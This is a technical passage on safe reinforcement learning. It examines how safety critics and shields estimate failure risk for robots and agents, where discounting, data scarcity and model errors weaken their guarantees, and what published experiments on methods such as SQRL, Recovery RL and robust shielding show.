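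Srinivasan and colleagues departed from this definition in their implementation by drawing $a'$ from the unfiltered policy, because the critic was so pessimistic at the start of training that it rejected most safe actions. They also trained the critic on a small buffer of recent runs, which seemed to improve its estimates.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic on a random policy before the agent starts on its task, because such a policy explores widely and is easy to implement. However, the risk of an action under a random policy can be lower than under a sensible one. In the example, "approach" has a risk of 0.040 under the random policy, less than half the 0.092 for an agent that always retreats from the Ledge but keeps returning to it.

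### What discounting hides

With a discount factor of 0.9, a safety critic scores an inevitable failure 50 steps ahead at $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. This is below a threshold of 0.02, so the critic allows the action. Srinivasan and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. With these settings, an inevitable failure seven steps ahead scores 0.082, so the critic allows that action too.

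*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) treats the discount factor as the probability that the run continues. A critic with a discount factor of 0.7 therefore predicts the risk of an imaginary run that has a 30% chance of ending harmlessly at every step and lasts 3.3 steps on average. The critic's output is a correct probability for that run, but the real robot's run doesn't have these random harmless endings.

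Discounting also removes most of the advantage that policy risk has over minimum risk. An agent that always approaches from the Path and always retreats from the Ledge will eventually fall, so its undiscounted risk is 1. With a discount factor of 0.7, "approach" scores 0.0095 and "retreat" scores 0.014. Both are below a threshold of 0.02, so the agent can again repeat this loop without limit.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, point out that with a discount factor of 1, the critic's target is exactly the probability of a violation, provided that a violation ends the run. With any smaller factor, a threshold of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of failure. One reason to accept this distortion is that the discount acts as a soft horizon, which has the same benefit in very long runs as a shield's finite horizon.

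A fixed horizon avoids some of this, but Ju and colleagues reintroduce a discount by giving an unsafe label less weight the further away the failure was, because they consider such labels less reliable. A state from which failure is certain still scores 1, since all its labels are unsafe. But if half of the runs from a state fail 20 steps later, a weighting factor of 0.9 per step would lower the estimated risk from 0.5 to 0.11.

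### Where the failures come from

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), starts with pre-training in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator or a robot that moves slowly. The agent learns an easier version of the task, and the critic learns from the agent's failures. The task policy uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, so that the buffer covers many kinds of mistakes.

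Next, during fine-tuning on the real task, the critic tests every action. An extra term in the training objective penalises the task policy for proposing actions with an estimated risk above the threshold, so the policy learns to propose actions that pass. Srinivasan and colleagues set the threshold and the discount factor during pre-training because trying different values on the real task would itself cause failures.

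In 2020 they tested SQRL in three simulated environments:

- In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of cases during fine-tuning.
- A four-legged robot called Minitaur had practised running at 0.3 metres per second and had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and soft actor-critic without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
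- A five-fingered hand had practised quarter turns of a cube and had to turn it further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than all the other methods, but plain soft actor-critic did the task better.

These figures exclude failures during pre-training, and the practice tasks closely resembled the final ones. The results show that a critic can carry over to a somewhat harder task and, in a variant with 25% more foot friction, to slightly different physics. They don't show what happens when the new task leads the agent into unfamiliar states.

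Srinivasan and colleagues also varied the threshold in the lava environment. The agent took the long way round at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. The discount factor listed for this environment is 0.65, so neither threshold is a probability of falling. A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious, but a designer has to find the right setting by experiment.

Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, begins with a stored set of failures. The examples must show different ways of violating the constraints, but they don't have to show the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot has to pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements close to it, so the gripper would likely knock something over.

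The program uses these data to train both a critic and a backup policy, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call a recovery policy. The backup policy learns to minimise the critic's estimate, and it takes over from the task policy in the same way as in RECREG. This addresses the weakness of sampling, because the backup policy can supply a braking action even if the task policy never brakes. The critic learns the risk of the two policies in combination because the agent uses both.

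In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successful runs to violations. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times the ratio of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Leaving out the pre-training made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and the backup policy after pre-training worsened them less. In most tasks, the backup policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger, but the backup policy could not get the agent out of it, perhaps because it took over too late. In the block tasks, a backup policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that only followed the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensated for errors in the critic.

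As a good critic makes the agent safer, safe records fill the buffer, and the network can become worse at recognizing failures. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe records in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This conflicts with the advice of Srinivasan and colleagues to train on recent runs, because the preserved failures come from older, less capable policies. Oversampling failures also inflates the risk estimates. If 1% of all records are unsafe but they make up half of every batch, a state with a true risk of 1% gets an estimate of about 50%. The critic can still rank states correctly, but a designer cannot read its output as a probability.

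Some methods don't need recorded failures. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) starts from recordings of an expert performing the task safely. One network estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. For states that appear not to belong, training lowers the expected reward towards that of the closest demonstrated state, so the agent has less reason to go there. This avoids staged accidents, but it discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states even when they are harmless, and it gives no estimate of risk.

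### Raising the estimates on purpose

A critic that underestimates risk causes accidents, while one that overestimates it only makes the agent slower or less useful. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the estimates upward:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{buffer}}\,[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Minimising this term lowers the estimates for actions in the buffer and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect. The term reverses the sign of the one used in conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from stored data and underestimates rewards.

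A short calculation shows what the term does. If the critic is a table and the rest of the loss is half the squared error, the loss is smallest at

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y(s,a)$ is the average target and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the buffer's records for state $s$. The estimate goes up for actions that the policy chooses more often than the buffer contains them, and down for the others. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the shift is never negative.

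The adjustment to the estimate can be negative for a single action. Suppose the buffer contains "retreat" and "cross" equally often, the current policy retreats 90% of the time, and the targets are correct, at 0.01 for "retreat" and 0.05 for "cross". With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for "retreat" rises to 0.05 and the estimate for "cross" falls to 0.01. The average over the policy's choices rises from 0.014 to 0.046, as intended, but a threshold of 0.02 now blocks the safer action and allows the more dangerous one. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, also note that the method overestimates risk only on average and not for every action.

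In normal use the effect is probably more helpful. The buffer mostly contains actions that passed the test, so it has few of the actions that the policy proposes and the critic blocks, and the term raises the estimates for those actions. The same mechanism makes a mistaken rejection hard to correct, because the agent seldom tries the blocked action again.

Newer designs add caution in other ways. Ju and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points and average only the most pessimistic predictions. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, so this adds caution mainly in unfamiliar states. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs and constrains the average of the worst outcomes. This helps when accidents differ in severity or costs add up over a run. It adds nothing when the signal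 is binary and runs end at the first failure, because the probability of failure then determines the whole distribution.

### Worst margins instead of summed failures

A binary signal is 0 right up to the moment of the crash. Many robots can measure how close they are to one, and critics based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability use this information. Reachability analysis is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. It needs a margin $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in unsafe states. The value of a state is the worst margin that will occur along the best possible path from there. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation for a system without randomness:

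$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state, and $V$ is now a margin and no longer a risk, so high values are good.

In the double integrator, a standard test problem, a particle moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1, and the controller can accelerate it by at most 1 in either direction. Suppose the particle is at 0.5, where its present margin is 0.5, and is moving right at a speed of 0.6. With full braking it stops after $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$, at 0.68, so the value, its worst margin, is 0.32. From the same position at a speed of 1.2, it needs 0.72 to stop and reaches 1.22 even with full braking, so the value is −0.22.

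Exact calculation becomes impractical beyond four or five state variables, according to Chen and colleagues. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version that a network can learn from recorded transitions. Chen and colleagues adapted it to continuous actions, with the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\{h(s),\ Q(s',a')\}$$

where $a'$ comes from a separate backup policy that tries to maximise the margin. They used it for a simulated racing car whose critic received only the camera view and the speed.

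They also compared this reachability rule with the SQRL rule and the conservative rule, training all three on the same data from a random policy. The test problems were the double integrator and Dubins' car, a simple vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. For Dubins' car, a state counted as safe if the car could still reach a given circle. The correct answers are known for both problems. Chen and colleagues scored each critic by the probability that it ranks a random safe state above a random unsafe one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reachability rule scored close to 1 on both problems, with little variation over five repetitions. The SQRL rule did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on Dubins' car, and the conservative rule did worse than the SQRL rule on both.

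Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the reachability rule had access to distances and the other two only to a binary signal. The result therefore supports measuring distances where possible more strongly than it supports the rule itself. The conservative rule scored poorly either because its added term raised some estimates more than others or because it used a different discount factor and learning rate. Raising all estimates equally would not have changed the ranking.

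Discounting distorts this kind of critic too. Suppose a car stays one metre inside the road edge for the next four steps and is certain to be one metre outside it on the fifth. With a factor of 0.85, the learned value is $1 - 2 \times 0.85^5$, or about +0.11, which marks the state as safe. Chen and colleagues raised the factor from 0.85 to 1 during training so that the distortion would shrink as the critic improved. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different discounted update designed to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the correct place.

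Reachability critics have become common. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains one on stored data for cars that have to swerve or brake hard. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses one to guide a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. If the critic's values were exact, an agent that started in a safe enough state would stay safe forever, but the paper states that this guarantee does not hold for its learned approximation.

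Most of these designs need a backup policy or a filter that corrects the task policy. Rao and colleagues instead train a single policy for both the task and safety. They cap the expected reward of an action by its safety value, so the agent gains nothing from reward it can reach only by being unsafe. The safety critic predicts this policy's behaviour and learns faster than the reward estimate so that it can keep up as the policy changes. They report almost no violations after training on simulated control tasks.

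However, their safety value averages over random outcomes, so it can be high even when an action has a small chance of disaster. Suppose the margin is 1 at the Goal, 1 on the Ledge and −1 after a fall. If the agent falls one time in twenty when it crosses, and the discount factor is close to 1, the value of "cross" is about $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The critic therefore rates the action as clearly safe.

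## How much data a critic needs and how many failures it costs

A safety critic that starts with only a failure signal cannot predict a failure until it has recorded one. Suppose the agent has crossed the Ledge ten times without falling. Every recorded signal is 0, so a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits the data perfectly. But if each crossing carried a 5% chance of falling, the agent would still have a 0.60 probability of crossing safely ten times in a row. No training method can determine from these records alone whether the Ledge is harmless or dangerous. Such an agent therefore has to fail a few times, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out.

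Starting the critic with high risk estimates for every action does not avoid this problem. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action over another, and it still has to try them to find out which estimates are wrong.

### How many tries a rare failure takes

If an action fails with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. For "retreat", with $p = 0.01$, this drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so the agent needs 299 retreats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. For "cross", with $p = 0.05$, it needs 59 tries.

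The same formula shows how much a clean record is worth. After $n$ tries without a failure, the largest risk that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One hundred clean runs are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. To support a claim that the risk is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million independent tries without a failure. A single failure among them raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

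Estimating the size of a risk takes more data than detecting it. For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of failures seen. Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Seeing that many takes about 10,000 tries for "retreat" and about 100 million for an action with a one-in-a-million risk.

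Real training data may be less informative than these counts suggest. Successive steps in a run are not independent, and a million steps on a dry floor give the critic little information about a wet one. The policy also changes during training, so old runs don't directly measure the policy risk of the new one. However, a neural network pools records from similar states, so it doesn't need 299 retreats from every point on the Ledge. This helps as long as the states the network treats as similar are similarly dangerous. Critics that learn from distances to obstacles also get information from near misses.

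### The failures of conservative critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their conservative critics on five simulated tasks. In two, a point-shaped agent or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Episodes lasted 500 steps unless a failure ended them early, and the researchers ran each experiment with four random seeds. For the walking robot, every method started from a controller that could already stand, so the results exclude failures from learning to stand.

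The main comparison set a limit of 0.03 on the probability of failure per episode. It tested the conservative critic against an ordinary learning algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, constrained policy optimization, and a safety critic made of 20 networks. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with the earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures but took longer, so much of the conservative critic's benefit was a shorter period of frequent failures at the start of training.

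That phase remained even when the researchers set the limit to 0, and they still saw "quite a few failures", which they attribute to errors in the critic early in training. They report that failure rates fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes, which for a limit of 0 can only mean that the rate came close to zero. An agent that kept exactly to a limit of 0.03 from the start would fail about 15 times in 500 episodes, and these agents started above their limits. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

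Many comparisons of safe learning methods leave this phase out of the main score. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast simulation benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and uses it to compare seven methods that take costs into account. It counts a method as safe on a task if, after 500 million training steps, the final policy's average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. A Lagrangian method was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight, but was safe in only 71%.

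These percentages do not reflect what happened during the 500 million training steps before the evaluation. A method could exceed the cost limit for most of its training and still count as safe at the end, so Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training separately. The conservative critics, for example, exceeded their limits for hundreds of episodes before meeting them. The final evaluation can also miss rare accidents. If all 128 episodes passed without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 2.3% per episode.

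In the benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. If other tasks vary as much, the four seeds used for the conservative critics are enough to show a large difference between methods but not to estimate a failure rate precisely.

### A failure bound that exceeds one

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the failure probability of the policy after each update. It has the form

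$$V_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + c\,\epsilon_C, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and holds with high probability under the conditions of their theorem. Here $V_{\text{new}}$ is the failure probability of the new policy and $\chi$ is the limit set by the designer. The sampling error $\zeta$ arises because the algorithm only has a measured failure rate for the old policy. With 100 episodes per round, for instance, a clean round is compatible with a true rate of 3%, which is as large as the limit in the main experiments.

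The other two terms involve the safety advantage, which is the risk of an action minus the average risk of the old policy's actions in the same state. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates this advantage. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the true advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in that state. $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

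The last term is there because a changed policy visits different states. A small change at each step can lead the agent to places where the old measurements no longer apply, and the effect can build up over a run. For their experiments, the researchers used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives

$$c = \frac{0.99\times\sqrt{0.02}}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400$$

If the new policy is one percentage point riskier than the old one in a single state, $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.01 and the last term is at least 14. A failure probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 14 gives no information. The last term alone makes the bound uninformative once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds about 0.0007.

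Only the $\Delta$ term can help, and it equals $-100\Delta$ at these settings. To cancel the last term, the critic has to overestimate the advantage by at least 14 times $\epsilon_C$. Since $\epsilon_C$ can't be calculated before the update, the proof uses a worst-case value of 2, which requires an overestimate above 28. But the critic's output is capped at 1, and the true and estimated advantages both lie between −1 and 1, so the overestimate can't exceed 2. The condition in the proof therefore cannot be met with the settings used in the experiments.

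Smaller policy updates would make the condition easier to meet, but with an average overestimate of 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, nearly 80,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. With larger overestimates, the critic rejects almost every action. The rule of taking the least risky of 100 candidates lets the agent keep acting, but according to the paper's appendix, this rule breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

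The experiments suggest that the theorem doesn't explain the low failure rates. The guarantee requires the coefficient $\alpha$, which controls the overestimation, to be large enough, but values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance. The filter and the modest size of the policy updates may be the main reasons failures were rare.

A further theorem concerns the total number of failures. If the limit $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the training rounds $t$, the number of failures after $T$ steps grows no faster than

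$$\sqrt{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,T}$$

up to a constant factor, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The average number of failures per step then tends to zero. The total, however, may keep growing forever. If an agent on such a curve has failed 100 times after a million steps, it will have failed 200 times after four million and 1,000 times after 100 million. The theorem also doesn't limit how many of these failures happen on the first day.

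For realistic numbers, the bound takes a long time to become useful. An agent can fail at most once per episode, so the bound is informative only when it is lower than the number of episodes. In a small problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, episodes of 500 steps, and a constant factor of 1, that happens after 2.5 billion steps, or five million episodes. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so the formula gives no finite bound. The proof also drops the terms with $\Delta$ and $\epsilon_C$, which is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the last term of the earlier bound. Otherwise, the proof does not rule out failures growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

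### What SQRL's safety theorem assumes

SQRL, the method that pre-trains a critic on an easier task, has a theorem of its own. It concludes that every policy the agent uses while learning the new task keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues make four assumptions "for this analysis (but *not* in our experiments)":

- **The critic is exact.** After pre-training, it gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action it has experienced. A network trained on a finite number of failures will not achieve this. The implementation also computes its targets with the unfiltered policy, so even perfect training would give the risk of a different policy from the one in the theorem. And when the filter and the policy risk depend on each other, as with the agent that approaches the Ledge 90% of the time, an exact critic may not exist.
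- **No action has a small chance of immediate failure.** The probability of moving into any given unsafe state is either zero or above the threshold. "Retreat" violates this with a threshold of 0.02, because it leads to a fall with probability 0.01. At SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, the assumption excludes every slip with a chance of up to 10%. Robots with noisy movements presumably have many such slips.
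- **The pre-training data cover the new task.** They include all the states and actions that the agent will meet during fine-tuning. This is doubtful whenever the new task requires new behaviour, such as running at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3.
- **Every safe state has a safe action.** This means an action with some chance of leading to another state that is not itself unsafe. The assumption is usually true but too weak. A car that can no longer stop before a cliff still satisfies it until the last moment. The filter needs an action whose risk is below the threshold, and on the Ledge there is none if the threshold is 0.005.

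The theorem also depends on an unlisted assumption that the physics stays the same. The critic learns the transition probabilities of the pre-training environment, but one experiment then raised the foot friction by 25%. Even data covering every state and action would have shown only the outcomes at the old friction. SQRL's low fall rates are evidence that critics can still work after moderate changes of this kind, but they do not follow from the theorem.

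### Moving the failures to a cheaper place

Since the critic needs failures to learn from, developers can try to collect them where they do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using simulators, slow-moving robots, human supervision and existing records such as car accident data. Their own pre-training took 50,000 steps (at least 1,667 episodes at the lengths they used) for the navigation task, 500,000 steps (at least 1,000 episodes) for the four-legged robot and a million steps (at least 10,000 episodes) for the hand with the cube. The reported fall rates don't include these practice episodes.

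Simulation makes large numbers of tries practical. In a speed test, CRAX simulated around a million steps per second on one graphics processor for its two fastest tasks. At that speed, three million episodes of 500 steps take 25 minutes. A physical robot would need almost a year of uninterrupted operation to complete as many episodes at ten seconds each. However, the absence of failures in the simulator only supports a claim about the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues note, for example, that their physics engine does not yet support certain types of collision between rigid bodies.

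Staged failures, such as the collisions and toppled blocks used to pre-train Recovery RL, can be much more informative than random ones. The table lists the data that Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied for each task. Its last column shows how often the backup policy was already in control when a violation occurred during later learning. The first figure in that column is for a backup policy that minimizes the critic's estimate, and the second is for one that plans with a learned model.

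| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violating state | Later violations with backup policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | Almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | Almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
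| Maze, camera images only | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Surgical robot, camera images only | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

On the first block task, Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 transitions and became significantly worse only with fewer. If those transitions had the same share of violations as the full dataset, they included only about 18 violating states. Collecting data in situations where blocks tend to fall requires far fewer transitions than waiting for the agent to find rare failures by chance.

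The number of recorded violations does not explain how well the critic recognized danger. The first block task had the fewest, but the backup policy was in control during nearly all of its later violations, which suggests the critic had recognized the danger. The image-based maze had almost ten times as many recorded violations, yet the critic missed a substantial share of the later ones. On the surgical robot, it missed all of them. Camera images and moving obstacles seem to make danger harder to recognize, even with a few thousand examples. In CRAX, learning from images also made the cost limit harder to satisfy, especially when the camera was outside the agent.

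Recovery RL's advantage in successes per violation is calculated without the violations in the stored data. The comparison is still fair to the other methods with a safety critic, because they received the same data. The ordinary algorithm and the one with a reward penalty did not use that data. The surgical robot results come from three runs per method, compared with ten in simulation.

Staging failures changes which actions appear in the data but not what those actions lead to, so a critic can still correctly estimate the risk of steering towards a wall from staged examples. Accident logs are less reliable if they were selected by outcome. In a file containing only journeys that ended in a crash, every manoeuvre appears to lead to a crash, including those that drivers routinely complete safely. To estimate risk, the critic also needs records of journeys without a crash.

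Human knowledge can replace some of the failures a critic would otherwise learn from. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 records to the buffer before training and labelled each as safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. This significantly reduced failures for the conservative critic and also improved the other methods. The labels are more informative than the usual failure signal because they mark the trap itself, while the usual signal arrives only after time spent in traps has used up the car's health counter. But someone has to know where the traps are, and that knowledge is already part of what a developer needs to specify a shield. Demonstrations of safe behaviour require less knowledge of the hazards, but they don't give the critic examples of failure.

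### When the new setting lies outside the data

A neural network produces a risk estimate for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. An estimate of 0.01 may be based on thousands of similar cases or extrapolated to a speed the robot has never reached, and the filter treats both the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of handling unfamiliar inputs to future work.

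A critic that wrongly rejects a safe action tends to keep rejecting it, because the agent doesn't collect the data that would correct the error. If the critic underestimates the risk instead, the agent enters danger but collects data that can correct the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's weaker performance on the cube task to excessive caution. With the four-legged robot, they found that continuing to train the critic on the new task significantly improved the reward by making the critic less pessimistic.

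Continued training works slowly if the old data are plentiful. Suppose the critic has seen 1,000 retreats from the Ledge with 10 falls, and then ice raises the risk of retreating from 1% to 5%. If the critic simply averages all records, its estimate after $n$ icy retreats is on average

$$\frac{10 + 0.05\,n}{1000 + n}$$

This exceeds a threshold of 0.02 only after about 333 icy retreats, during which the agent falls about 17 times. A small buffer of recent runs, like the one in SQRL, would react sooner, but it would hold fewer failures, so its estimates for rare events would be less precise.

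Another option is to vary the training conditions in simulation. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot with randomized foot friction and body and leg masses, and suggest this as a way to move to physical robots. The critic's training data then covers a range of surfaces and loads, but not hazards that nobody thought to vary, such as a loose cable on the floor. All of SQRL's tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how well its critic would work on a real robot.

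## Shields whose model is wrong or has to be learned

A shield's guarantee covers only the world its model describes, so a hazard missing from the model, such as a loose cable, can still endanger a shielded robot.

### How a correct shield can fail to protect

Suppose rocks sometimes fall on the detour, but the model lists the Goal as the detour's only outcome. The shield then computes a risk of zero for the detour. It may even make the agent less safe, since it sends the agent along the detour whenever it blocks "approach". A model can also include a hazard but give it the wrong probability. If rain raises the risk of "retreat" from 0.01 to 0.05 and the model keeps the old value, a shield with a threshold of 0.02 still allows the agent onto the Ledge, because the old value for the way back is below the threshold.

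A shield also needs the agent's correct state. If a sensor reports the Path while the agent is on the Ledge, the shield looks up the risks for the Path, so it can misjudge an action even when its risk values are correct for every state.

Finally, the specification may be incomplete. Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, with two alternative safety requirements. The first is only that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The second forbids running out of oxygen, being hit by an enemy, or surfacing without a diver. A shield can enforce the 30-step rule perfectly and still let the submarine run out of oxygen.

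More data can correct wrong probabilities and reveal some hazards missing from the model. It can't complete a specification, because the records don't mark an event as a violation unless someone has defined it as one. It also can't expose a faulty sensor without a separate record of the true state.

### How small errors add up over the horizon

The usual measure of error in a transition model is the total variation distance. For one action in one state, it is half the sum of the differences between the true probabilities $P$ and the model's probabilities $\hat P$:

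$$\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

Suppose an action leads to a fall with probability 0.011, the model assigns it probability 0.010, and the remaining probability goes to the Goal in both cases. The distance is then 0.001. Let $\eta$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

To see what this does to the risk over $H$ steps, imagine two copies of the agent with the same policy and the same starting state, one in the real environment and one in the model. Their random outcomes can be linked so that, as long as both copies are in the same state, the next step separates them with probability at most $\eta$. The chance that they separate at any time within $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\eta$. If they never separate, either both reach an unsafe state or neither does. The true risk and the computed risk can thus differ by at most

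$$\big|Q_H(s,a) - \hat Q_H(s,a)\big| \le H\eta$$

This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the minimum risk. An error of 0.001 per step can become an error of 0.02 over 20 steps, which equals the threshold in the Ledge example. The bound is nearly exact for a walkway where every step carries a 0.001 risk of falling that the model omits. The predicted risk over 20 steps is zero, but the true risk is $1 - 0.999^{20} = 0.0198$. In most environments the error will be smaller, because some mistakes concern states the agent rarely visits and others cancel out.

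Goodall and Belardinelli use this relation in reverse. To keep the computed risk within a tolerance $\varepsilon'$ of the true risk, they require a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon'/H$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a horizon of 20, each distribution has to be accurate to 0.0005. The shield must then subtract the tolerance from its threshold, so with a threshold of 0.02 it can safely accept only actions whose computed risk is below 0.01.

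### What observed frequencies miss

When the probabilities are unknown, the simplest remedy is to count outcomes and use the observed frequencies as the model. This works badly for rare events. After 20 tries of "cross", there is a $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, chance that the agent has not fallen once. In that case the estimated probability of a fall is zero, so the shield allows crossing at any threshold. For "retreat", the chance of no failures in 20 tries is 82%.

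The estimates can also rank the actions by risk in the wrong order. After 20 tries of each, "cross" has fewer recorded falls than "retreat" about 7% of the time. A shield that falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk would then choose "cross", which is five times as dangerous.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested shields of this kind in variants of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pacman game. With small to moderate numbers of samples, the shields frequently failed to reach the required probability of safety, although the agents often earned high rewards. The computation on the estimated model was correct each time, but it could not account for how few samples were used to estimate each probability.

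### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

Robust shielding, the remedy in the same paper, replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The program samples every state-action pair repeatedly and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each possible outcome. The intervals come with a PAC guarantee, meaning that all of them contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence for "cross" and "retreat" together, which have four uncertain transitions in total. After 20 crossings without a fall, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 0.22, so a shield with a threshold of 0.02 blocks crossing.

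The program then computes the minimum risk as a game against an adversary, who picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow:

$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, V(s')$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of all distributions that fit the intervals, and $V$ is again 1 in an unsafe state. The shield works like ProbShield, in which the agent assigns a permitted risk to every possible next state. The average of these risks must now stay within the current limit even when the adversary chooses the probabilities.

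The paper proves two properties of this shield. It is sound, so every policy that follows it respects the limit for the whole run under all probabilities in the set. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the limit therefore holds in the real environment, both during training and afterwards. The shield is also optimal, in the sense that for any policy that is safe under all those probabilities, it allows one that earns the same reward. (If the computed bound on the minimum risk is loose, the reward can be slightly lower.)

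A policy that is safe in the real environment may still look unsafe under the worst probabilities in the set, and giving it up costs reward. The proof gives an idea of how much. Let $e$ be the most by which uncertainty can raise the risk of the best safe policy above the limit, and let $\kappa$ be the margin by which a more cautious policy stays below it in the worst case. If the agent decides at the start of each run which of them to follow, it stays within the limit by choosing the cautious policy with probability

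$$\frac{e}{e+\kappa}$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 0.02$, the agent has to be cautious in half of all runs. If more data lower $e$ to 0.002, this share falls to 9%. Robust shielding therefore restricts the agent little where safe behaviour is easy, but a lot where even the safest policy barely meets the requirement.

Counting also can't prove that an outcome is impossible, even if it never appears in the data. To rule outcomes out, the method needs either a graph of the environment from the designer, listing the possible outcomes of each action, or an assumed minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.01 in the Path and Ledge example, the program needs about 710 detours with the same outcome before it can rule out a different outcome, at 95% confidence for the whole model. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of possible transitions, so an environment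 with millions of them needs about three times as many samples per action. The method can still miss a hazard rarer than the assumed minimum.

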